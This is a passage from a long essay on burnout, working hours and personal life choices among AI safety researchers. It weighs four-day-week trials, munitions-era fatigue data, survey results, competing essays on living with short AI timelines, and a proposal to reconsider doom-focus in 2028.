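Shorter hours may not account for all of the benefit. People who cut eight hours or more reported larger falls in burnout than those who cut one to four, but companies that made large cuts did not do significantly better than companies that made small ones. People may also have benefited from belonging to an organisation that had publicly reorganised its work, whatever happened to their own hours. A researcher who starts leaving early while her colleagues carry on as before might therefore benefit less. She might also benefit less if her burnout comes from lost hope.

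The trial did not measure whether people produced as much in four days as in five. Its closest measure was work ability, which Fan described to Cara in *New Study Bolsters Public Health Case for a Four-Day Work Week* as a stand-in for workers' own assessment of their productivity. People who feel rested may be right that they work better, but they also have a reason to say so if they hope to keep the extra day off. Schor told Cara that the team had some performance data from companies and would like more complete figures.

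More than 90% of the companies kept the shorter week, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Similarly, the munitions Committee said it knew of no employer who had shortened hours and wanted to lengthen them again. In both cases, the employers who tried shorter hours were probably those with the most reason to expect success. Fan's team did not assign companies to the trial at random, and it warns that its results probably overstate the benefit an average company would see. The comparison group only partly solves this, because those 12 companies had reasons for staying out.

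Other trials measured performance more directly. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* (Armitage, Souter and colleagues, 2026) describes a British trial in 2022 in which company revenue stayed stable and 57% fewer staff left. An English council maintained or improved 22 of its 24 performance indicators, and a German trial in 2024 found no significant change in revenue or profit. These results suggest that output need not fall in proportion to hours. They are still a rough guide to what workers produced, since a firm with long contracts could get less done for six months before its revenue fell.

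Taken at face value, the munitions curve predicts that going from 39 hours to 34 would cut output by 13%, because both figures are well below the point where returns began to fall. Office work may tire people sooner than shell-making did. The reorganisation may also have saved enough time to make up for the lost hours. Armitage and colleagues report that employers in one Scottish trial credited changes such as protected time for focused work, more efficient meetings and automation of routine tasks. An organisation convinced that AI is an emergency could make the same changes and still work five days, and the trials cannot show that it would get less done than it would in four.

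### Applying the results to research

A factory can measure its weekly output by counting finished fuze bodies. Research output is harder to measure, because a researcher may spend a month on an idea that fails, or save a year by noticing in an afternoon that a project is pointless. There is therefore no particular reason to apply the 49-hour figure to research. Thinking might become unproductive well before physical work does, or an absorbed researcher might stay productive for longer than someone repeating one operation on a lathe. Soon notes that even a modern call-centre study conflicts with the munitions data on whether a threshold exists.

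If research did follow the munitions curve, that would offer some support to Buck, the commenter who thought some people should try working 60 hours a week instead of 35. A 60-hour week with a day off would produce about 59% more than a 35-hour week. Salamon's answer to him was about judgement, and the munitions figures provide little evidence on that because they measure how much people produced at a task someone else had chosen for them.

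A modest loss of judgement could cancel such a gain even if bad work were only useless, not harmful as Schmied fears. On the same curve, going from 50 hours to 60 adds about 11% to output. A rested researcher might have a 60% chance of choosing a worthwhile project, with her work worth nothing if she chooses badly. If the longer hours lower that chance below about 54%, she does less good despite getting more done. Nobody measured such an effect in the factories or the four-day-week trial, so the example shows only how small a loss of judgement would cancel the gain.

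Evidence from jobs where mistakes are easier to observe suggests that such losses are plausible. Pencavel cites research in which hospital nurses were more likely to make errors on shifts longer than 12 hours and in weeks longer than 40 hours. In another study, medical interns had more car crashes after extended shifts. The munitions committee thought that fatigue was more noticeable in managers and foremen, whose work was mostly judgement, than in the workers, and that it probably did more damage. Nursing errors still differ from a poor choice of research direction, which may take years to recognise.

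For AI safety researchers, the case for a weekly day off is stronger than the case for a short week. The munitions workers produced almost no more in seven days than in six, even when their shifts were only eight hours long. A day away from a project also gives a researcher a chance to reconsider it. Someone who already takes that day off and works 45 hours a week has much less reason to expect more output from cutting back to 35, though it might well make them happier and less likely to burn out.

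A 14-week trial that Armitage and colleagues are running at the University of Sussex may provide better evidence on mental work. It aims to recruit at least 150 adults, about half of them on reduced hours with full pay. Participants who consent will wear sleep monitors, give blood samples and have brain scans while doing a task that tests their ability to hold back a response. The team also tracks performance at work, but employers choose how to shorten the week, and the team has not assigned the reduced hours at random either.

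## Burnout as loss of hope rather than overwork

*Burnout, depression, and AI safety*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI safety workers usually burn out or become depressed because they have lost hope rather than because of overwork. They spend their days on something they expect to fail, and they think they will die if it does. The post's author reports knowing many people who took weeks or months off and had exactly the same problem when they came back.

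Those cases fit the lost-hope explanation, but they also fit others. Someone who returns to an overloaded job may relapse because of the workload. Time off may also do little good if a person spends it reading alarming news about AI. And people who recovered after a month away had less reason to keep talking about their burnout, so the author may have heard mostly from people who hadn't recovered.

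According to the post, readers should first judge how likely their work is to help, and stop if the odds are too low to make it worthwhile, because their hopelessness is then justified. But depression also makes people hopeless, so a depressed researcher may abandon a good project. The post describes two ways to tell the difference. One is to ask whether other plans feel hopeless too, which would suggest that the mood came first. The other is to compare when the pessimism about AI safety and the low mood began. Someone who gave AI safety poor odds for years and felt fine should look for another cause. It makes sense to do both checks before deciding whether to quit, and probably to ask a colleague for a second estimate.

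### Staying motivated at long odds

That leaves people who think their work is a good bet but will probably fail. Suppose each of a researcher's projects independently has a 2% chance of making a real difference. After ten projects, there is still an 82% chance that none of them has. The work may be well worth doing if success would help prevent a catastrophe, but she will probably never see it pay off. The post says that humans did not evolve to be motivated by expected value, meaning the worth of an outcome multiplied by its probability. It suggests several ways to make up for this:

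- choose an approach whose day-to-day process is enjoyable, so that the time was well spent even if the plan fails
- spend one to three minutes a day imagining that the plan works, perhaps while brushing your teeth, or write such scenarios in a notebook kept on the dinner table
- add more hopeful people to your life, and perhaps ask hopeless friends to talk about it less for a while, without abandoning them
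- read or watch the lives of people who persevered and won, such as the campaigner against the slave trade in the film *Amazing Grace*

Enjoying the process seems the soundest of these techniques, because it doesn't require anyone to change their beliefs about AI, though it could tempt researchers to choose pleasant problems over important ones. The others work partly by making success feel more likely, which is useful if despair has made a person's estimate too low but risky if the estimate was right. The post says people form their beliefs socially, so someone who chooses company for its hopefulness also changes which arguments they hear. Biographies have a similar bias, since few people write them about campaigners who persevered and lost.

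Some ways of coping don't require better odds. Scammell and DivineMango (2023), in *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, collected dozens of them from LessWrong and elsewhere. Duncan Sabien suggests judging yourself by whether you did the best you could, not by whether the world survived. Jeffrey Ladish borrows the idea of "playing your outs" from card games. A losing player looks for the few draws that could still win and plays as if one of them will come. The compilation recommends starting with a post by Ruby, who warns that any way of coping should keep people in touch with reality, even when that is uncomfortable.

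Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, uses something close to Ladish's method. She lets herself feel sad about the futures in which nothing she does could matter, then acts as if she lives in one where her actions could. This is a reasonable way to choose between actions, because her choice makes no difference in the other futures. It would mislead her in deciding whether to switch causes, because that decision depends heavily on the chance that AI safety is hopeless.

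### Toner on sustainable motivation

In a talk to effective altruists, AI policy researcher Helen Toner also doubted that breaks are enough to prevent burnout. She compared the usual view, that work drains people and rest restores them, to *The Sims*, a computer game in which a diamond above each character's head turns from green to red as they tire. But a weekend off after a stressful project sometimes doesn't help at all, while someone on a good team may find long hours exciting.

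Her own trouble came about a year and a half into a job at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. She was helping the organisation grow, exploring AI policy, managing a few people and running other projects, and she felt she could do none of it well. She pushed herself harder, until on some days she wanted to run away and live by the ocean. When she finally told her manager, Holden Karnofsky, he thanked her for raising it and said that just working harder would never solve the problem. Working evenings and weekends might add 25% or 50% to her hours, but talking to colleagues and dropping less important tasks could perhaps make her five or ten times as effective. Those last figures are guesses, and few people can expect so large a gain. But even a 50% gain from better priorities would match the most she could hope for from the extra hours.

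Toner's story doesn't fit the lost-hope explanation well. She cared deeply about the work, loved her coworkers and felt lucky to have the job, and she never mentions expecting the work to fail. Her problem was overload. A holiday would probably not have fixed it, since the same projects would have been waiting when she got back. So burnout that persists after time off may still be caused by overwork.

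She defines sustainable motivation as a rhythm a person can keep up for decades, and tests it by asking whether they could live the rest of their life the way they live now. She accepts that the answer will sometimes be no. A sprint can be a great decision if the person chooses it deliberately, believes it is worth the strain, and tells the people they work and live with, who can help ensure it ends. She compares working close to burnout without these precautions to drunk driving, because colleagues have to take over the work when someone collapses.

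When someone asked Toner for a standard, she suggested 40 to 50 hours a week, a little more for some people and less for others, so she wasn't arguing for short hours. She also warned that recorded hours can be hard to compare. At Open Philanthropy and its sister organisation GiveWell, some staff stopped the timer whenever they paused to think, while others left it running as they checked Twitter.

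### What the job demands–resources model supports

Evangelia Demerouti, Arnold Bakker and two other psychologists proposed the job demands–resources model of burnout in 2001, and it has become one of the standard accounts. Demands are the parts of a job that take sustained effort, such as a heavy workload, time pressure or distressing material. Resources are the parts that help people reach their goals or cope with the demands, such as control over the work, useful feedback and support from colleagues. In the original model, high demands lead mainly to exhaustion, while a lack of resources leads mainly to disengagement. Later versions add personal resources, such as optimism and confidence in one's abilities.

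This supports much of what Toner and *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* agree on. A holiday removes demands for a few weeks, but it doesn't give a researcher more control or better feedback when she returns. Hopelessness also fits the model. An AI safety researcher may get almost no feedback on whether her work reduces the danger, and she has little control over the companies that build the most capable systems. Both could make her detached and cynical even if she works only 35 hours a week.

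Workload is one of the model's main demands, so the model does not support the claim that overwork is usually irrelevant to burnout. A hopeful person who takes on too much can still become exhausted. In the four-day-week trial, burnout fell when employees worked fewer hours, which is consistent with this, although those employees were not trying to prevent a catastrophe.

The model also implies remedies that the post mostly leaves out. Imagining success for three minutes a day might strengthen someone's optimism, but it doesn't change the job. A researcher who gets no feedback could take on a project with results she can check within a month. One who feels powerless might move to a project whose results someone is waiting for. These changes would be worth trying even for someone who remains pessimistic about AI.

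### A survey of about 80 people

The best-known figures on distress in this kind of work come from Clearer Thinking, which develops tools for self-improvement. It posted an open invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum to an anonymous survey about the psychological challenges of working on high-impact problems. The invitation was for people working on AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health and other causes, as well as people who had left such work. The survey took about five minutes, or 10 to 15 with the optional questions.

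Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, presented the results to Rodriguez in a podcast recorded in June 2026. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, and Rodriguez's written summary gives the total as about 80. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. Respondents ticked the problems they faced on a list, and the median was six.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
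|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome (a secret fear of not being good enough) | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry about the work | 54% |
| Work at least moderately less effective because of these problems | 52% |
| Had considered cutting back or leaving | 45% |

Very few appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

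These numbers don't establish the burnout rate in AI safety. Even if Clearer Thinking had picked the 80 respondents at random, the 59% figure would have a margin of error of about 11 points. But respondents volunteered for a survey that announced its subject, and people who had experienced burnout were probably more likely to take part. If they were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, a true rate of 42% would produce a result of 59%. The survey could also understate burnout, because the most exhausted people may have stopped reading the forum.

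Greenberg said that burnout could mean anything from a loss of motivation to feeling too stressed to function, a much looser definition than the WHO's. "Some experience" could include a bad month several years ago. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show that high-impact work is unusually hard on people. When *Nature* surveyed 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% said they had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. Many AI safety workers share the postdocs' short contracts and competition for permanent jobs, and those pressures don't depend on how dangerous AI is.

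The survey is a rough test of the lost-hope explanation. Burnout was reported by 59% of respondents and hopelessness or depression by only 29%, so even if everyone who reported hopelessness also reported burnout, about half of those with burnout did not report hopelessness. Some may have lost hope without wanting to say so, and respondents in AI safety may differ from the rest. But the result fits poorly with the claim that burnout usually comes from a lack of hope, and the most common complaint was being unable to stop thinking about work.

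Toner described this problem in people who told her they had "failed" to get anything done on a Sunday. They had spent the day trying to work and feeling bad about it, which she did not count as a break. To avoid this, she left her laptop at the office on weeknights and kept work email off her phone. She advises people who constantly check email to have colleagues call if something is urgent.

Greenberg thinks that compulsively reading news about AI maintains fear. He compares it to the habit of a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of it. The friend studies the weather reports before every trip and cancels if they look doubtful, so he only ever learns that flying is safe when he has been vigilant. Greenberg advises people in the field to pick a few trusted sources and ignore the rest, so that they can stop checking without worrying that they have missed something important.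 Unlike flying, AI may pose a real and large danger, but as Rodriguez points out, reading every update does not make anyone safer.

Greenberg also reports that some respondents became less anxious once they began concrete work on the problem. They may have been less anxious to begin with, but the job demands–resources model would predict a drop in anxiety if the work gave them more control.

### Support and whom it misses

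Scammell and DivineMango published their compilation in April 2022, after Eliezer Yudkowsky's post about dying "with dignity" had prompted many others to write about how they coped with the prospect of doom. They updated it a year later. They warn that advice that is great for one person may be bad for another, and that their list cannot replace professional help. The compilation is a useful catalogue, but it provides no evidence about which approaches work, and a reader in distress has to sort through conflicting advice. For example, some posts tell people to separate their feelings from the odds, while others say that grief and fear are rational responses.

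Rethink Wellbeing offers more structured help through free groups in which peers guide one another through cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The organisation's operations lead wrote that earlier groups, drawn from effective altruists and other ambitious do-gooders, suggest a potential gain of four to eight hours of productivity a week (10–20% of a 40-hour week). But people tend to join such groups when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway, so the figure means little unless similar people who did not take part improved less. The figure also comes from the provider and is not specific to AI safety workers.

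Ordinary CBT may need some adaptation for people who have already studied the evidence on AI and concluded that the danger is real. Therapists often ask anxious clients to weigh the evidence for and against a fear, which helps when the fear is exaggerated, but Greenberg thinks this is unhelpful for these clients. *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* gives the case of Bella, whose therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational. She becomes more anxious because even her therapist doesn't understand her.

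*Knowing too much alone* argues that people need support that "doesn't need an hour of onboarding first", rather than more general encouragement to look after their mental health. The argument rests on analogy, as the post acknowledges, but it would explain why help can be hard to use even where there are plenty of therapists.

The problem is probably worse far from the main centres. The advice to "surround yourself with people who are hopeful" is hard to follow in a city where nobody else is thinking about AI risk. According to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, it is easy both to work and to live with AI safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who had returned to an ordinary job in Philadelphia wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that people elsewhere find very little support or understanding. He advised those without a job in the field to contact their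 representatives in Congress every month or two and otherwise try not to think about AI much.

Joining the community doesn't always solve this. A newcomer commenting on the LessWrong copy of *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* had found AI safety much less supportive than other technical fields, with some lovely exceptions, and was unsure about staying. Rethink Wellbeing wants to recruit more people from AI safety but has trouble reaching them. It advertises mainly on the forums, in Slack channels and through organisations where it has contacts, so people with the fewest connections are the least likely to hear about it.

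## Protecting a life outside work

Toner kept her evenings free by leaving her laptop at the office. This keeps people from working at home, but they may still spend the evening wondering how much time they have left. Two writers have publicly disagreed about whether people who expect transformative AI soon should let that expectation shape their private lives.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who works on communicating AI risk, published *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* on 29 January 2025 in the newsletter she writes as Sarah. In the months that followed, Rafael Ruiz de Lira, a philosophy PhD student at the London School of Economics who posts as Rafael Ruiz, urged people to live as if they had only ten years left. He did not start writing his post as a reply, but he quotes her essay at length and calls the post "a sort-of indirect reply" to it. The two are friends, and he held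 back his draft for months because he worried that it would seem rude.

### The case for slowness

Hastings-Woodhouse describes moving between a Fast World, where everything may be unrecognisable within a few years, and a Slow World, where there is always next year. She can stand the Fast World for minutes or hours before her mind recoils. She thinks people trying to reduce AI risk should work in the Fast World but not live in it.

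The pleasures she wants to protect are repetitive. She drinks three cups of coffee in bed on a Sunday, rewatches the same TV shows after a few months' gap, and goes to the same pub with her housemates every other weekend, then wastes the next day with them recovering. Counting how many are left would change these pleasures, because someone who believes she has about a hundred Sundays left may feel she ought to do something more memorable with this one.

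Her more serious argument is about other people. Being happy for a friend who gets engaged means looking forward with them to decades of marriage, and grieving means facing many years without someone. An "unspoken countdown" would make both feel smaller. She also fears coming to pity strangers, such as commuters and schoolchildren, as if they were swimming against a tsunami they couldn't see. She would dislike that attitude in herself even if the forecasts were right. The only commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of her essay agreed and warned of a "subtle self-satisfaction" in predicting the end of the world.

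Believing in short timelines doesn't spoil life for everyone. One LessWrong user, who in 2022 saw a decent chance of dying within ten years, found the thought very motivating. They had got back together with a long-term partner, learned to write a kind of software they had always admired, and given more to charity. One of Ruiz's readers treats every meeting with friends as possibly the last, and so makes the effort to fly out and see them. Hastings-Woodhouse herself says that short timelines have made her appreciate the world more. Her argument therefore works best as advice for people who react as she mostly does.

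She calls the Slow World a form of denial and says she wants to delude herself as thoroughly as she can. She may need less delusion than she thinks. The forecaster in the opening example gives a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive after 2030, and marriages could survive its arrival. The long and happy future she imagines for a friend could well happen. Someone who was 95% sure of human extinction by 2029 would have to pretend much more.

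In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)*, Hastings-Woodhouse said she plans for short timelines at work but otherwise tries to live as if the world in 50 years will look much as it does now. She sets aside hours for something completely different and recommends spending less time on Twitter. She also keeps a TikTok feed of people trying cakes in bakeries, though AI has started to appear there too. When she first became worried, she read as many people's timelines as she could find and tried to work out her own, but she now thinks too much of this is counterproductive. She admits she still spends longer in the Fast World than she would like on some days.

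### Ruiz's case for speed

Ruiz agrees that the Slow World is a form of denial, and he counts that against it. He expects AI to bring either abundance, with diseases eradicated and lives greatly extended, or the end of life on Earth. He argues that people have little time to influence the result, and that the few who understand this should multiply their efforts. He also wants different things from life. He thinks pub evenings and weddings are fine in moderation, but they don't make his life worth living. He cares about the large questions of philosophy, science and politics.

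The EA Forum Team's automatic summary of his post lists some habits he recommends, including ruthless prioritising, playing media at high speed, avoiding fiction and becoming a public intellectual. He allows occasional breaks. The summary also lists the downsides he admits: anxiety, burnout, alienation from social norms and a reduced capacity for slow pleasures. Another downside is that an ambitious person will want to move to San Francisco, which he visited and found unsafe and dystopian. He sometimes wishes for a chamber that would stop time so he could watch Netflix or get fit.

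He thinks this life may suit only a very small minority, although he suspects that most other people should rethink their priorities too. In the comments, he said he would give very different advice if he worked directly on AI safety, and might recommend digging deep into one topic to become a world expert or make a breakthrough. His own field is moral progress, where he believes a philosopher does most good by drawing on many subjects and arguing in public. His reading habits are therefore not meant as a model for AI safety researchers.

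One reader asked Ruiz how he could care about big things without caring about the small ones that make them up. He answered that his concern for others comes more from a principle of impartiality than from empathy. He worries about the suffering of insects without feeling warmth towards them, and thinks impartiality can mean giving friends and family a lower priority. Someone whose concern for the future begins with particular people would have much more to lose by living as he does.

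### A good life and effective work

Both writers combine claims about what makes life good with claims about what makes people effective. How much of a good life anyone ought to give up for the work is a moral question. If a study found that researchers did 5% more useful work when they gave up weekends at the pub, Hastings-Woodhouse could still go, because she values those weekends for themselves. If it found that they did less useful work, Ruiz would have a reason to go, though he might still be bored.

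Hastings-Woodhouse makes one claim about effectiveness. She extends Greenberg's warning that people decide badly when they believe they have only one option to people who believe they have very little time. They may spend money they later miss, drink too much, or overlook opportunities that take longer to bring benefits. This is plausible, but she supports it only by analogy. The claim also applies more to rushed choices than to long hours, so a person could work very hard and still avoid the mistake.

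Ruiz claims that a faster life has more influence on the future. He treats time as interchangeable, so that an hour saved from leisure becomes an hour for something important, but he says in passing that this leaves out burnout. Burnout matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether they can keep up such a pace for ten years. A commenter who liked his core idea pointed out that speed is not the same as impact, and that Ruiz gave no argument that taking in more information improves judgement. The commenter added that the symptoms Ruiz describes make decisions worse, and that difficult problems need stability and time to correct mistakes.

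Another reader recognised much of the Fast World from mania and hypomania, its milder form. The similarities included racing thoughts, very long hours, a sense of special importance and decisions that others consider reckless. The reader was not diagnosing Ruiz and accepted that some people may live this way in good health. But they warned that it is hard to tell a grandiose delusion from a sound conclusion when the work does seem critical to humanity's future. Anyone with a history of such episodes has a strong reason to be wary of Ruiz's advice, even if it makes other people more productive.

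Hastings-Woodhouse's essay seems to have helped some readers. Several people at an effective altruism conference told her they liked it and were sending it to others. People on Twitter vehemently disagreed with each other about Ruiz's post. One forum reader was surprised that Ruiz had feared a backlash, because so much advice on coping with AI already amounts to telling people to try harder.

### A weekly rest day

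A weekly rest day is the easiest of these choices to defend on both grounds. In *Sabbath hard and go home*, Hoffman, who posts on LessWrong as Benquo, describes a camping trip on which he forgot his spare battery and kept his phone mostly off. He soon found that he could think about parts of his life that had been too overwhelming the day before, and wished he had done this years earlier. He realised that keeping a Sabbath would have given him the chance within seven days of noticing a problem, and again a week later. Hoffman grew up Jewish and used to think the traditional rules were silly, but he now believes that something like them preserves leisure that modern technological life would otherwise destroy.

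His story is one person's experience, but taking such a day off probably reduces output only a little. If working Sundays added as little to research as it did for munitions workers on eight-hour shifts, a researcher who gave up all 104 rest days in two years would gain at most about two weeks' output. Even for someone with a two-year timeline, the lost output would have to be many times larger before the day off became hard to justify.

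A fixed day off works better than a promise to rest when things calm down, because people who believe in an emergency will rarely think that things have calmed down. The rule can still allow exceptions for real deadlines. How the person spends the day matters more. Hoffman's phone was off, and a day of reading AI news would not have given him the same leisure or distance from his problems. The rule is also easy to drop. A researcher who tries it for two months will have lost eight or nine working days if it doesn't help her.

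### Saving for retirement

Decisions about money are harder, because the benefit of saving may be 30 years away. In *AI Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) accepted that AI is a reason to do the most important things on one's list early and to give fun somewhat more priority. He also repeated the story that the RAND Corporation's nuclear planners did not pay into their retirement accounts because they did not expect to live long enough to need them. A reader searched for a source and found none, so the story is weak evidence of how people who expect a catastrophe behave.

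Some readers moved a little in that direction. One, aged 34 and with plenty of assets, planned to save less for retirement and spend the difference now. Another was eating out more and living in a slightly nicer flat, and would spend less or work a bit longer if 2050 turned out normal. This reader thought the trade was good even if a normal 2050 were certain. Hastings-Woodhouse, however, told the Future of Life Institute that it makes sense to save because short timelines could be wrong, and people who don't save may find in five years that they have nothing left.

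A hypothetical 35-year-old researcher saves $10,000 a year, earns 4% a year on her savings after inflation, and plans to retire at 65. She is thinking of pausing her saving for five years, spending the $50,000 she would have put away, and then saving enough extra to catch up by 65.

| What happens | If she keeps saving | If she pauses for five years | Which mistake can she repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
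| AI kills everyone within five years | She misses up to $50,000 of spending | She has enjoyed the money | She can't repair having saved, unless she sees it coming |
| AI makes everyone rich within five years | Her savings hardly matter | The same | There is little to repair |
| AI takes her job after five years, and no abundance follows | She has $54,000 | She has nothing from those years | She can hardly repair the pause without a salary |
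| AI takes her job when she is 55 | She has $298,000 | She has $270,000 | She has already repaired most of the pause |
| AI changes little before she is 65 | She has $561,000 | She has the same, after saving about $3,470 more a year for 25 years | She can repair the pause fully |

The pause is a fairly mild mistake if AI comes late or never. It is most harmful if AI comes early and she loses her salary but neither dies nor becomes rich, because she then needs the money and has no salary to replace it. Mowshowitz similarly wrote that starting with capital would be very important in some changed worlds.

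People disagree about how likely that is. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* mocks well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that only oligarchs will prosper after AI takes off, and calls such outcomes a "tiny shoreline" between annihilation and abundance. That may be right about the long run, but the researcher would still need her savings if abundance arrived a few years after her last pay cheque.

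Each dollar she saves in those five years becomes about $2.90 by the time she is 65. If a dollar is worth as much to her then as now, pausing is better only if she thinks there is at least a 65% chance that the savings will be useless. A short timeline alone does not imply that, because someone can be 90% sure that transformative AI will arrive before she retires and still have good reason to save. One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that his post kept confusing how soon AI would arrive with how certain doom was. If she wants more fun now, she could halve her saving for five years instead of stopping. She would keep a cushion of about $27,000 and need to save only about $1,730 more a year afterwards.

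### Having children

Neither Hastings-Woodhouse's essay nor Ruiz's argument for speed settles whether to have children. Living as if the future will be normal means deciding much as one would have anyway. A person who wants to spend every hour on the largest problems may see a child as a distraction, but one of Ruiz's readers, who claimed to be living as if only five years were left, listed having kids first among the things they were doing about it.

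Readers of *AI Practical Advice for the Worried* were divided over having children. One would have loved to have healthy children but had decided against it because he or she did not want them to die early. This reader said the decision had nothing to do with career success or contributing to AI safety. The 34-year-old who was saving less thought biological children had become less likely, since the couple would not be ready for three years and the partner was older, but adoption was still possible. A third reader feared that AI might cause unimaginable suffering that a child would live to experience. Another was puzzled that people agreed with this comment, since most people on LessWrong seemed to think such suffering was very unlikely for anyone now alive.

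How much weight to give the fear that a child will die early depends on the chance of catastrophe, which may be much lower than the chance that AI transforms the world. It also depends on whether a short, happy life is worth having. Parents who think their child has a 20% chance of dying before the age of ten also think the child has an 80% chance of living past that age, possibly in a much better world. People can agree on those numbers and still disagree about what to do.

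Unlike a pause in saving, having a child cannot be undone, and a decision to wait can be reversed only while the person is still able to have or adopt one. A 28-year-old can postpone the decision for three years, perhaps to finish an urgent project, and lose little, but for a woman of 40 the same delay may mean never having a biological child. Waiting may not resolve her uncertainty about AI timelines either, since forecasts in 2029 may still range over decades. If she wants a child and would want one in an ordinary future, a short timeline gives her little reason to wait.

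People who already have children have to decide what to tell them. Mowshowitz would not hide the danger from his own, but he saw no use in dwelling on the idea that they might not grow up. One parent wrote that her daughter learned about the dinosaurs at about four and sometimes looked out of the window to check for an asteroid, but did not seem disturbed. In the mother's experience, learning about death led to some tears at bedtime and few other obvious effects.

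## The proposal to stop and reconsider in 2028

People who save for retirement while expecting transformative AI within five years are protecting themselves in case they are wrong, but few have decided what would convince them that they are. In June 2025 Michael "Valentine" Smith, who co-founded the workshop organisation Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), proposed a date for checking. His *Consider chilling out in 2028* asks LessWrong readers to pause and seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 feels "basically like it does today".

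Smith proposed that people stop and reconsider in January 2028 rather than in 2025. *AI 2027* had gone viral, and he thought that by then people would have a reasonable idea of how much it had got right. He called this a kind of collective "stop loss order", after the instruction an investor leaves with a broker to sell if a price falls to a certain level. Investors set the level in advance because they may find reasons to hold on later. Smith expected people who fear AI to find similar reasons in 2028. They would admit that timelines had turned out a little longer than they thought, then insist that AGI really was around the corner now. He compared this to a Shepard tone, an auditory illusion in which a looping sound seems to rise forever.

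### Why Smith wants a review

Smith thinks alarm is useful to people trapped in a burning house, but that if the house is sinking into quicksand over several decades, alarm exhausts them and leaves them in the same danger. In his view, the AI risk community has spent about twenty years frightening people into donating, taking up research or frightening others. He also blames fear for bad behaviour he has seen, such as deceit about the purpose of projects, and he admits that his own past "isn't pristine".

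Researchers could test the claim about exhaustion by following the same people for several years to see whether those who stay frightened get less done or leave. One commenter suggested starting with PANAS, a standard mood questionnaire, and adding heart-rate data from smartwatches for anyone who distrusts self-reports. Smith offered to help design such a study if someone else led it. Evidence for the claim would be a reason to motivate people differently, but not to work less on AI safety, because the danger would remain even if it developed slowly.

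Smith's suggestion that some of the fear is projected personal pain is much harder to test. He imagines people who were hurt as infants, before they had any concept of themselves or their parents, and who now experience that pain as part of the world. When they gather, they confirm one another's horror but never feel comforted, so the horror has to grow. Smith is not sure that this is happening, and he says people can project such pain onto a real danger just as well as an imaginary one.

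Several readers objected that the source of a belief does not show whether it is true. One called the argument too close to Bulverism, which means explaining why an opponent is mistaken without first showing that they are. Another asked whether people should have listened to those who told them to relax about Covid. Smith replied that someone can have a panic attack in a building that really is on fire. Proving that the fire is real does not show whether panic is distorting that person's choices. This is fair, but it also means that readers can't use his account to judge how dangerous AI is.

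One commenter suggested that people could test Smith's account immediately by comparing how much attention a subject gets with how much it matters to reducing the danger. The commenter thought AI timelines grip people far more than their practical importance warrants, while the opposite is true of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Too much talk about timelines would therefore support Smith. The commenter's impression was that Smith's account fits one group of people in AI safety but not another, and their guess was that the first group is the majority. However, the test requires judging how much each subject matters, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about that too.

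Other readers offered explanations that don't involve infancy. Nate Showell suggested that believing in the end of the world excuses people from small, unpleasant tasks, such as paying bills and washing dishes. Another thought that people who share a fear get some of the companionship that a shared hope would give them. Smith said he was not attached to the trauma theory. His broader claim is that frightening predictions spread partly because they are frightening. Salamon had raised a similar question under her own post about emergencies. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, gave a small example that summer, which Zvi quoted in *AI #123*. After four weeks of travelling, Patel found that his median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved later, to 2036, and he joked about how strongly time in San Francisco causes short timelines.

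Smith also complains that the community has no shared picture of a good future. When he joined in 2011, its members hoped to build a movement of unusually sane and competent people who would improve many parts of life. CFAR ran good workshops but did not produce such people, and he thinks nothing replaced that hope. He compares telling people only what to avoid to taking a toxic marker from a toddler, which works less well than offering a colourful whisk in its place.

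A survey could establish whether people in AI safety agree on the future they want, but showing that such agreement would help is harder. Smith believes that focusing on a danger can steer people towards it. He points to safety efforts that may have sped up AI, including what he sees as CFAR's part in inspiring Elon Musk to create OpenAI. But hopeful people could have made the same mistake, and Smith describes CFAR's early years as hopeful, so the example is weak evidence that the lack of a vision caused it.

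None of these complaints depends on the date, and some readers asked why anyone should wait two and a half years to act on them. Smith answered that he would prefer not to wait, but had found it prohibitively difficult to persuade the community to consider the complaints immediately. He thought the community might accept a prediction that everyone had agreed on beforehand.

### Habryka, Kokotajlo and the choice of date

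Oliver Habryka, who leads the team that runs LessWrong, objected that 2028 was too early. Most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, and he guessed that the proposed strategy made no sense under about 80% of the predictions people had registered. Few expected anything terrible to have happened by 2028, so reaching that year safely would not refute their predictions. He would instead watch for the point at which companies can no longer scale up AI just by spending more, and must wait for the world to manufacture far more computing hardware. Progress might slow markedly then.

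Smith said he hadn't known this, because almost everything he heard was about AGI in the next few years. He admitted that he had not engaged with people's actual forecasts, and that choosing a date people would collectively treat as significant was much harder than he had assumed. Habryka agreed that coverage was biased towards very short timelines. He thought this was partly justified, because the earliest dates are the ones that require action now, but he expected many people to conclude that the field had confidently predicted AGI by those dates. He wanted to help produce something like *AI 2027* for later dates.

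Smith also asked whether *AI 2027* gave a sincere timeline or a date chosen to be close enough to scare people. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed the timeline was that short. His median was now the end of 2028, having moved about a year later over the past year. He pointed out that a footnote on the scenario's front page had given its authors' medians as somewhat later than 2027. Someone joked that things sounded fine if the trend continued, since an event that recedes by a year every year never arrives. Smith had described this pattern, although one year of it is not much evidence.

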